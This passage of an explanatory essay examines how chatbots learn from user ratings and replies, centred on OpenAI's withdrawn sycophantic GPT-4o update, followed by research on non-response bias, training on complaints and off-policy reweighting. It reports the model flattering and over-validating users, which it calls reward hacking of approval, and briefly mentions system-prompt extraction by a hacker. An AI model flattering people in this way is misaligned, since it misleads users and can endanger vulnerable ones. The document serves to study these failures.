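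OpenAI then gave the remaining candidates to some users in A/B tests. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return rates had by then become an important measure at the company. OpenAI itself says only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

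Choosing the most popular candidate could have favoured flattery even without a thumbs reward in training.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

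According to the employees, testers had correctly identified the problem before the release. OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection.

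OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good test scores and a successful A/B test. It launched the update, and later said this was the wrong decision. The testers had worried that HH pleased people too much, and the A/B test couldn't have ruled this out because it only showed that people liked the model.

### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the update fairly subtle. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost at once.

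By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The system prompt may have been part of the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier one told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI says that Sunday's new prompt removed much of the negative impact. But this doesn't prove that the old prompt caused the flattery, because an instruction not to flatter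 can also suppress a habit the model learned in training.

The version OpenAI restored, which staff called GG and which had been released in late March, was also flawed. OpenAI described it in its posts as more balanced, but Altman said on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. They write that OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day.

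If the separate thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain why the March version was also sycophantic. LUPO is an obvious possible cause, because OpenAI was already using it and it also rewarded answers people liked. But nobody has published evidence that LUPO was responsible, and OpenAI may have changed other things in the March update.

OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to To Vima, people briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that one reason was that the model's potential for harmful outcomes was hard to contain.

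### What OpenAI has admitted and what is still unknown

In its first post, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, it conceded that its offline tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and that it should have paid more attention to its testers. It also said it hadn't recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the metrics looked good.

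How much the thumbs reward contributed is still unknown. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams that examined HH found its training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The *Tech Brief* calls the case reward hacking and says that the system learned to favour answers that would please the customer immediately. That explanation is plausible, but it is more certain than anything in OpenAI's posts.

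OpenAI could investigate this by retraining HH without the thumbs reward but otherwise unchanged, and then retraining the previous version with only the thumbs reward added. It hasn't published results from either experiment. Even these experiments might not establish how much of the failure the thumbs reward caused. In the illustration with two changes, reversing either one puts honesty ahead again, so the whole failure could be attributed to either change.

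OpenAI also hasn't published HH's rate of sycophantic answers, the size of the A/B test or the name of whoever approved the release. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues the company should have had tests for sycophancy. He also asks what such tests would have shown, and whether the rollback had fixed ChatGPT. The reports about GG suggest it hadn't.

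Investigators may eventually fill some of these gaps. A June 2026 subpoena demands records on ChatGPT's sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI wanted this behaviour. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a design feature and alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states sued in October 2026, citing sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. The public evidence shows that OpenAI rewarded and selected for approval, but not that it set out to make the model flatter people, which its Model Spec discouraged.

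Another lawsuit may be more informative about the earlier versions. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who attempted suicide, cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the April update, but many of the conversations quoted in the complaint took place in March. In one, the man worried that he was "in a crazy delusion", and ChatGPT told him that doubt was part of the journey. If the quotations are accurate, they are further evidence that GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable before HH. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing to a week for the original GPT-4o launch in May 2024, compared with more than six months for GPT-4. That was a separate decision, and more time wouldn't necessarily have helped in April 2025 if OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy.

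### How the three positions explain the failure

People who favour direct optimisation can say that OpenAI applied the method badly. A thumbs-up is an immediate reaction to one answer, and the company seems to have given such reactions too much weight. The reward example partly supports them, since the honest answer still scores higher when the thumbs reward has a low weight. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and in a December 2025 memo Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thinks the company has dealt with the worst effects of the approach.

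But a longer-term signal would not necessarily have helped. Users were already more likely to come back to HH every day, so adding daily returns to the reward could have made the flattery worse. A developer would need to measure an effect that takes longer to appear, or something other than whether people return.

Those who would use reactions only as evidence think OpenAI should have used the thumbs ratings to investigate problems, not as part of the reward. A thumbs-down is a good reason to have someone look at an answer, and users' complaints exposed the problem with HH within about two days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. Meta's team kept its thumbs-up predictor out of the main reward for a similar reason, having found that it gave flattering answers higher scores. But the A/B test was also evidence, and it was misleading. Keeping reactions out of training wouldn't have been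 enough if OpenAI had still used them to choose which version to release. The Model Behavior team's judgement was better, but the company gave it less weight than the metrics.

Researchers who think that rewarding approval teaches manipulation would have expected roughly this result. They can also point out that the problem with the withdrawn update was easy to detect, because its flattery was so crude that people joked about it. The earlier version, which OpenAI restored as the default, attracted much less ridicule. Still, there is no public evidence that the update singled out vulnerable users and treated them differently, as the chatbots did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. It seems to have flattered almost everyone, which is probably why OpenAI found out so quickly.

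## How much ratings and replies reveal about answer quality

Ratings as a whole can mislead even if every thumbs-down points to a real problem, because most users never rate an answer and those who do aren't a random sample. Statisticians call this non-response bias.

### Who leaves a rating

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, 10,000 users will produce 80 positive ratings and 60 negative ones. Only 57% of the ratings are positive, which makes the chatbot look much worse than it is.

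Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the bias from who chooses to rate. A hundred times as many ratings would cut the random error to a tenth, but the measured satisfaction rate would still be 57% instead of the true 80%. A developer could calculate the true rate from how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, but finding those two frequencies requires knowing how satisfied the users who don't rate are.

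Developers mostly want to compare versions, so they could tolerate a bias that was the same for every version. But a new version can change which users leave ratings. If a chattier version gets 1.5% of satisfied users to rate instead of 1%, the positive share of ratings rises to 67% even though nobody is more satisfied.

How often users rate answers varies a lot between products. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of a public research chatbot from Meta liked 3.4–4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3%. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that 372 programmers using Google's internal coding assistant rated only 0.6% of its answers.

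There is less evidence on who rates chatbots. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18–34, and 63% were men. But Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited respondents through social media, technical forums and a paid survey site, so the figures may reflect who answers surveys more than who rates chatbots. People who opt out of training may also differ from other users.

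### Finding feedback in replies

Users express reactions in their replies far more often than through rating buttons. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of programmers' messages and found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of them, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 7% of the messages were negative and 1% positive. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found an even larger share of negative reactions in 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, where 17% were negative, 1% positive and the rest neutral.

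BlenderBot's users, by contrast, pressed like slightly more often than dislike. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) suggests why replies are so negative: users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it. The balance of praise and complaint therefore depends partly on how users give feedback, as well as on how good the answers are.

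Estimates of how often replies contain feedback differ widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found feedback in about 12.8% of WildChat conversations with more than one turn. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing details as feedback. About two thirds of their conversations came from a set that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found to contain feedback. The conversations in that set came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations with many chatbots.

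Labelling a million conversations by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models, with mediocre results. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. In the 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 57% of the feedback that the model extracted didn't match the human labels, although many of these cases were debatable. A good deal of the "user feedback" in such datasets therefore consists of ordinary messages that a language model misread.

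Even a correctly identified reaction can be hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive, but a long conversation is often a sign of trouble, at least among programmers. Nam and colleagues found that programmers' conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones.

### Does training on replies work?

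Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that had drawn positive replies. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 78% of the time. When the researchers trained on randomly chosen chats instead, the figure was 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on chats at all rather than from selecting answers with positive replies.

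Shi and colleagues used complaints to build 20,281 pairs of answers. The rejected answer was the one the user had complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred one from a summary of what the user wanted. Training on these pairs raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions. Training on a similar number of pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback raised it to 30.5%. User feedback helped more clearly when Qwen 2 wrote both answers itself (36.1% against 29.2%), but in general it adds much less than a comparison with the untrained model suggests.

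Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 reactions from WildChat. They sorted the reactions into four levels: rejection, correction, engaged follow-up and satisfaction. For each answer, the model estimates the chance that the reaction is above each of the lower three levels, and the reward is

1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

so chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. This uses the order of the levels without needing pairs of answers.

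Complaints seem to carry information about the substance of answers, perhaps because people object to long answers that are wrong. On the hard version of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style, the larger WildReward model scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, another standard test, the same WildReward model scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. The models were built on different base models, so the training data may not explain all of the difference. Hearts seem less informative about substance, since Han and colleagues warn that their heart predictor, used alone, would mainly reward a positive tone.

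Reward models trained on the same amount of data were consistently better when the reactions came from ten times as many people.

But a small number of wrong labels can greatly change the results. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels where this had happened, about 0.3% of the data. The smaller WildReward model preferred a justified refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections, but in only 28.5% without them. The corrections also made the model worse on harmless requests, where the share of cases in which it preferred the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

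### The dispute over what replies are worth

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. For conversations in which users had complained, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint together. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for testing, and on 500 longer, harder requests from real users, taken from WildBench.

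| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may help only with easier tasks. Their other explanation, which seems more convincing, is that a complaint often reveals something the user hadn't said, so training on the improved answer teaches the model to guess at unstated wishes. Guessing helps with a short, vague question, but WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants.

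Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is much more useful than the usual evaluations show. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without simulated feedback explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

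In a repeat of the test on 1,000 real complaints, Gemini's revisions dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases when it was shown the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For Qwen, the figures were 53% and 26%.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions. It should always have preferred the revision made with feedback when only that revision had fixed the problem. With Gemini's revisions, it did so in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and only 34% of the real cases. The judge seemed to favour changes of style. In a further test, models were worse at judging fixes to problems they couldn't solve unaided.

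This is good evidence that feedback contains information a model lacks, and that a language model is a risky judge of whether the information helped. The results on real complaints are weaker. A model can address a complaint more easily after reading it, whether or not the complaint was fair. The automatic check of whether the model had addressed the complaint also agreed poorly with human annotators on real data, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

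The study also didn't train any models, so it doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' result. Because they used the same judge and scoring instructions for both benchmarks, a biased judge can't easily explain why the same training helped on one and hurt on the other, unless the bias is worse on harder tasks.

Another finding in the 2026 study may help explain the disagreement. Gemini classified only 47.9% of real complaints as ones that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint helps with that person's request, but training on it could teach a model to give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that applied only to the person making them before their test, while Liu and colleagues trained on everything their classifier flagged as negative.

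### When users thank a chatbot for failing

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempt 30 tasks a day for weeks in a simulated online shop. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When acceptance depended on the true outcome, the model's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then lost most of the gain.

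Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret the simulated shoppers' reactions. In three of five runs, this model mistook polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and the shopping model collapsed after one night of training on one to three of these failed attempts. An improved version first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five runs reached 53–60 by day 14 but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though few of the attempts they trained on were failures. They trained on only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

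In a customer-service simulation, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change to their booking. The system that judged conversations from their replies interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as successes were failures. Over 30 days of training on these judgments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so incorrect feedback may not explain the whole decline.

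These experiments used tiny models and simulated users, and most of what the models learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. A company training on millions of reactions wouldn't depend on one polite shopper, but politeness is a bias, like non-response, so more data doesn't average it out. Interpreting the feedback better can't fix the customer-service problem either, because the customers didn't have the relevant information.

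### Users compared with annotators

Ordinary users and annotators agree more than the dispute might suggest. Crowdworkers who reviewed messages that BlenderBot's users had rated agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Three workers judged each message, and a single dislike counted as disagreement with a like. The 30% disagreement with likes could therefore result even if each worker independently disliked only 11% of the messages that users had liked. Annotators also disagree with one another, as OpenAI's clinicians did.

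Users cover far more subjects and situations than an annotation project can, but their feedback usually contains little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that most of the usable feedback in chat logs consists of short retries and terse follow-ups. A developer can ask annotators to explain what is wrong with an answer and to judge answers that no user reacted to. Annotators cost more per judgement, though the developer also has to pay for the models that find and filter user feedback. Neither group is representative, because companies select their annotators and users decide for themselves whether to give feedback.

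Users know best whether an answer was too long, missed the point of their request or produced code that crashed. They are poor judges of answers about drug interactions or contract clauses, because people usually ask about such things when they don't know the answer. I expect users to give better feedback on style, formatting and anything they can check within minutes, and expert annotators to give better feedback on medicine, law, refusals and work whose result the user can't see.

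None of these studies trained models on users' and annotators' judgements of the same answers, though that experiment is the most likely to settle the remaining questions. A developer could sample many answers from a live product, keep the users' reactions, and pay annotators to judge the same answers, showing half of the annotators what the user wrote next. It could then train a separate copy of the same model on each set of judgements, at equal cost. Experts should score the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The developer should also check real outcomes, such as whether code runs or a booking exists, because language model judges may miss the improvements that matter. It should report results separately for tasks that users can check and tasks they can't.

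To measure the bias caused by users who don't rate answers, the developer would need to pick some of these users at random and pay them to rate the last answer they received. If nearly all of them agreed to do so, the gap between their ratings and the voluntary ones would show how biased the ordinary thumbs data is.

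## Correcting for bias when learning from logged conversations

Even if every user rated every answer honestly, a log would contain reactions only to the answers the old model gave. If a chatbot answers a mortgage question in two lines and the user presses thumbs-down, nobody knows how that user would have reacted to a full page. Search engines have a similar problem, because people mostly click on the results that the old ranking put near the top.

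Researchers call this situation a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler sees the payout only from the machine they played. Each round has a context (the conversation so far and anything known about the user), an action (the answer) and a reward (the reaction). The rewards for all other actions stay unknown. The logging policy is the policy that chose the actions in the log, and the propensity is the probability it gave to the action it chose. Off-policy evaluation uses the log to estimate how well a different policy would have done.

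### Reweighting the log

Suppose a chatbot picks its style at random, giving a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time. In 1,000 chats, 900 users get short answers and 90 like them, while 100 get long answers and 30 like them. If each like counts as a reward of 1, the average reward is 120/1,000, or 0.12. The developer is considering a new policy that picks each style half the time, which should do better, since users liked long answers at three times the rate of short ones.

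Inverse propensity scoring gives each logged reaction a weight:

weight = (probability under the new policy) / (propensity)

The estimate is the average of each answer's reward multiplied by its weight. A short answer here has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a long one has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 90 likes for short answers count as 50 and the 30 likes for long ones count as 150, so the estimate is 200/1,000 = 0.20.

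To see why this works, write μ(a) for the propensity of action a in some context, π(a) for its probability under the new policy, and r(a) for its average reward. The log contains action a with probability μ(a), so the expected value of weight × reward is

Σ μ(a) × [π(a)/μ(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a)

where the sum runs over all actions. The μ(a) cancels and leaves the new policy's average reward. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many such logs.

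The proof requires μ(a) to be above zero wherever π(a) is. If the chatbot had never given a long answer, reweighting the logs could not estimate how users would react to one. The propensities must also be correct, and future users and requests must resemble the logged ones. No unrecorded factor can have influenced both the choice of answer and the user's reaction.

That last condition fails easily. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive treatment looked better overall because doctors had mostly used it for small stones, which are easier to treat.

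Chatbot logs can mislead in the same way when users choose the model themselves, for instance by saving one model for hard questions. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a developer can still compare the models by running each one on stored requests and scoring the outputs with ratings from a small randomised experiment. The log isn't needed for a valid comparison, but it can reduce the error. In the paper's test on news summaries, with simulated user choices, adding 2,000 logged ratings clearly helped with only 20 randomised ratings. With 200 randomised ratings, ignoring the log worked slightly better.

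Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. In the example with short and long answers, the estimate of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.027, while a live test of the new policy on 1,000 chats would have one of about 0.013. The log gives only as much precision as about 220 live chats, because just 100 long answers represent half of the new policy's answers.

### Where reweighting has worked

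Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing's advertisements. An ad needed a minimum score to appear in the prominent spot above the search results, and they multiplied that minimum by a random factor, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. They used 22 million result pages to estimate what would have happened with a minimum about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of live pages that used the lower minimum. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This is strong evidence that the method works when the choice is simple and the system has tried the alternatives. The estimates became much less certain outside the range Bing had tried.

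Training a policy from a log is harder than evaluating one, because a training algorithm compares a huge number of possible policies and the one with the highest estimate may have got it by chance. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) therefore adds a penalty for uncertain estimates, which favours policies that the log covers well. On a dataset with 22 possible labels per item, the logging policy made 3.4 labelling errors per item. Training with ordinary reweighting reduced this to 2.8, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.2. Training on all the correct labels reached 1.2, so partial feedback was still a serious handicap, even though the researchers had simulated it from the correct labels.

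They also point out a problem with how developers score feedback. Suppose a developer scores each complaint as −1 and everything else as 0. A model that never gives any of the logged answers then gets an estimate of 0, the best possible, however bad its answers are. Shifting the scores to run from 0 to 1 avoids this, because answers missing from the log then get no credit.

### Why whole answers break the weights

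A chatbot writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities. If an answer has 200 tokens and each is 1.05 times as likely under the new model, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. In a log of 10,000 chats, a single like with that weight would add 1.7 to the estimated average, even though the true average can't exceed 1. If each token is instead less likely by the same factor, the weight is about 0.00006 and the chat adds almost nothing to the estimate.

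A code suggestion of ten tokens would have a weight of only about 1.6 under the same assumption, so reweighting suits autocomplete much better than chat.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but this is of limited help in correcting for bias. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* that such randomness is often local, so few of the answers take a really different approach.

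Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, tried to estimate GPT-4's win rate from human votes on other models' answers in Chatbot Arena, a public collection of votes between pairs of answers. Reweighting alone was off by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, too inaccurate to be useful. Some of the error may have come from estimating the weights with a classifier, which they did because they had no access to token probabilities.

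### Remedies and the bias they add

The simplest remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. With a cap of 3 in the example with short and long answers, the standard error falls from 0.027 to 0.017, but the estimate also falls, from 0.20 to 0.14. Clipping is biased against answers that the new policy would give much more often than the old one did. Bottou and colleagues instead drop examples whose weights exceed the limit and calculate how large the resulting bias could be.

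Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of chats. If 120 users had happened to get long answers, with the same like rates as before, the ordinary estimate would have been 0.229 and the self-normalised one 0.210. Self-normalising adds some bias, which usually shrinks as the log grows. But Bottou and colleagues warn that the method gives wrong results when some actions are poorly explored. If the chatbot had given only short answers, the self-normalised estimate would have been 0.10, the like rate for short answers, while the truth was still 0.20. Checking the average weight can help detect this problem, since it should be close to 1 but here would be 0.5.

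A developer can also avoid weights by using the direct method, which relies on a reward model's predictions. These predictions can be badly wrong for answers unlike those in the log.

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) applies this method successfully to a simpler task, in which a small language model picks one of several options and the log records only whether it was right. On a set of banking questions, learning from both right and wrong choices raised accuracy by 2.6 points over imitating only the right ones, and came within 1.5 points of training on the correct answer to every question. Adding propensity weights didn't help, as theory predicts when the model can represent the true rewards. But the feedback was simulated and mostly error-free, and a thumbs-up is a much less clear signal of whether a response was right.

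Doubly robust estimation combines predictions with weights:

estimate = average predicted reward under the new policy + average of weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)

Suppose the predictor predicts that users will like 10% of short answers and 25% of long ones. The first term is 0.175. In the log, users liked 30 of the 100 long answers, 5 more than predicted, so the second term is 5 × 5/1,000 = 0.025, and the total is again 0.20. The estimate is reliable if either the predictions or the propensities are right, but it can be biased if both are wrong.

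For long answers this protection mostly disappears. Xiang and colleagues show that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction is too, and the predictor's bias remains. In one version of their GPT-4 test, doubly robust estimation was off by 0.088. Their own method reduced the error to 0.049 by giving more weight to logged answers similar in meaning to the new model's. It assumes that the predictor makes similar mistakes on similar answers, which could be false when two answers differ only in the dose of a drug. They have tested it only on single exchanges.

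### Reweighting the choice of style, tool or prompt

A developer can evaluate broad choices, such as whether to answer at length or search the web, instead of exact wording. This leaves only a few actions, so the log is likely to contain many examples of each. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt for each user as the action. Grouping responses this way introduces bias when the old and new models' responses differ within a category. If the new model writes better long answers than the old one did, the old like rate for long answers no longer applies.

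Schweisthal and colleagues avoid this problem by still using the old model to write the answers. Their method, PolicyLift, sorts logged answers into a few types that predict the reward and learns which type suits each context. The old model then generates answers until one is of the right type. If it produces that type 5% of the time, this takes 20 attempts on average. On a public benchmark for personalised text, the average reward rose from 0.103 to 0.236, although the rewards came from a simulator trained on real users' responses. PolicyLift can't make the model write anything new, so it improves the choice of answer more than the quality of the writing.

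In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used 280 rated replies from a health chatbot to evaluate its choices of tool and style. Always using a tool raised the estimated overall reward from 0.044 to 0.304, though the reward partly measured whether the tools worked. Estimated satisfaction fell slightly overall, but by 1.4 standard deviations among people who knew little about health and were confident in their own abilities. These figures are too uncertain to act on because the study had only seven users, split into four groups, but they illustrate how a higher average reward can hide harm to a particular group.

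Agents that act over many steps are even harder to evaluate from logs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on logged runs and simulates the new agent inside it. This avoids importance weights, which can become extreme, but the evaluation can be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

The cleanest remedy is to train on fresh on-policy data, meaning conversations produced by the current model, which is why Cursor updates Composer every few hours. If the current model gives each token a probability only 1.001 times that given by the model that produced the data, a 200-token answer has an importance weight of about 1.2. Meta's better results with prompts from its newest model's traffic also support using fresh data, although its older data was out of date mainly in what users had written. Fresh data adds no reweighting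 bias, but users have to try the new model before the developer knows whether it is good.

### Missing ratings and misleading signals

A propensity is the probability that the chatbot gave an answer, not the probability that the user reacted to it. Suppose short and long answers each satisfy 60% of users, but satisfied users press like on one in six short answers and half of the long ones. The like rates are still 10% and 30%. The estimate of 0.20 would correctly predict likes under the new policy, but the increase from 0.12 would come entirely from satisfied users pressing the button more often.

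*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly points out that users are more likely to copy some kinds of answers than others.

A developer can estimate each user's probability of leaving a rating and use those probabilities to compute a second set of weights, as Ozolcer and Bae did. This works if the probability depends only on recorded facts, such as the length of the conversation. It fails if dissatisfied users are more likely to rate for reasons the log doesn't contain. The developer then has to survey some of the users who left no rating.

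Reweighting can't repair a misleading signal either. The best example is *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), which examined eBay users' star ratings for 69,412 product titles translated from English to Spanish. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these titles again, and their ratings showed no correlation with the users' (−0.05). This was partly because the experts agreed poorly with one another. Users may also have been rating the product, its picture or their experience with eBay.

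Training on the star ratings didn't improve the translation model. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100, was 28.4 before training and 28.2 after. Training on randomly shuffled ratings also gave 28.2. Kreutzer and colleagues had used a self-normalised method. Adding a doubly robust correction gave 28.4, the same as before training. That version did raise the predicted star rating, because the predictor overrated translations with serious errors.

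Shoppers' behaviour was more useful. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found products and translated their titles into Spanish. A shopper might type "candado" (padlock) and click on a title that used "cerradura" (lock). Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using the shopper's search words in titles that shoppers had clicked. Its translated titles contained 68.1% of the search words, compared with 63.2% for a model that imitated the logged translations.

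Training on the shoppers' behaviour taught the model which words they use, but raised BLEU only to 34.5, barely above the 34.4 reached by imitating the logged translations without feedback. The behaviour probably worked better than the star ratings because it came from people trying to find a product and showed which words they wanted.

Sometimes a developer can correct a noisy signal. If 20% of reactions are flipped at random, and a fraction p of answers are good, the observed share of positive reactions is

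0.2 + 0.6p

so an observed share of 0.5 means that p is 0.5, and a share of 0.62 means that p is 0.7. Yuan found that a correction of this kind recovered most of the accuracy of the model's confidence estimates. But the developer has to know how often reactions are wrong, and the errors can't depend on the answer. Flattery breaks the second condition because it makes positive reactions to bad answers more likely.

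### Which disputes a log can settle

Developers can use reweighting to find out whether users would have reacted better to a different mix of answers, as long as the old system tried each kind at random and recorded the probabilities. For example, they could learn whether users would press like more often if the chatbot asked more clarifying questions, or decide which of several styles to A/B test. It would help to randomise such choices in a small share of conversations, as Bing did with its ads. For a new model that writes quite different answers, an A/B test is much more reliable.

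Reweighting can't show whether users' reactions are a good training target. A perfect estimate would have correctly predicted that users would like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Reweighting also can't reliably detect harm to a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, only about two of the 100 long answers in the example would have gone to them.

The log also can't be used to estimate long-term effects, but for a different reason. Say a developer wants to know how people would feel after a month of only long answers, and each person has ten chats a month. If the chatbot picks a long answer 10% of the time, the chance that a given user gets ten in a row is one in ten billion, so the log almost certainly contains no such user. The developer would have to run an A/B test that assigns some people to long answers for the whole month.

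## What search engines and social media learned from optimising clicks

An A/B test can only show which version does better on the measure the developer chose. Search engines and social networks have run such tests for much longer than chatbot developers, usually to increase some form of engagement. They therefore have the longest record of whether people use a product more because it gives them more of what they want.

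### Position bias in search

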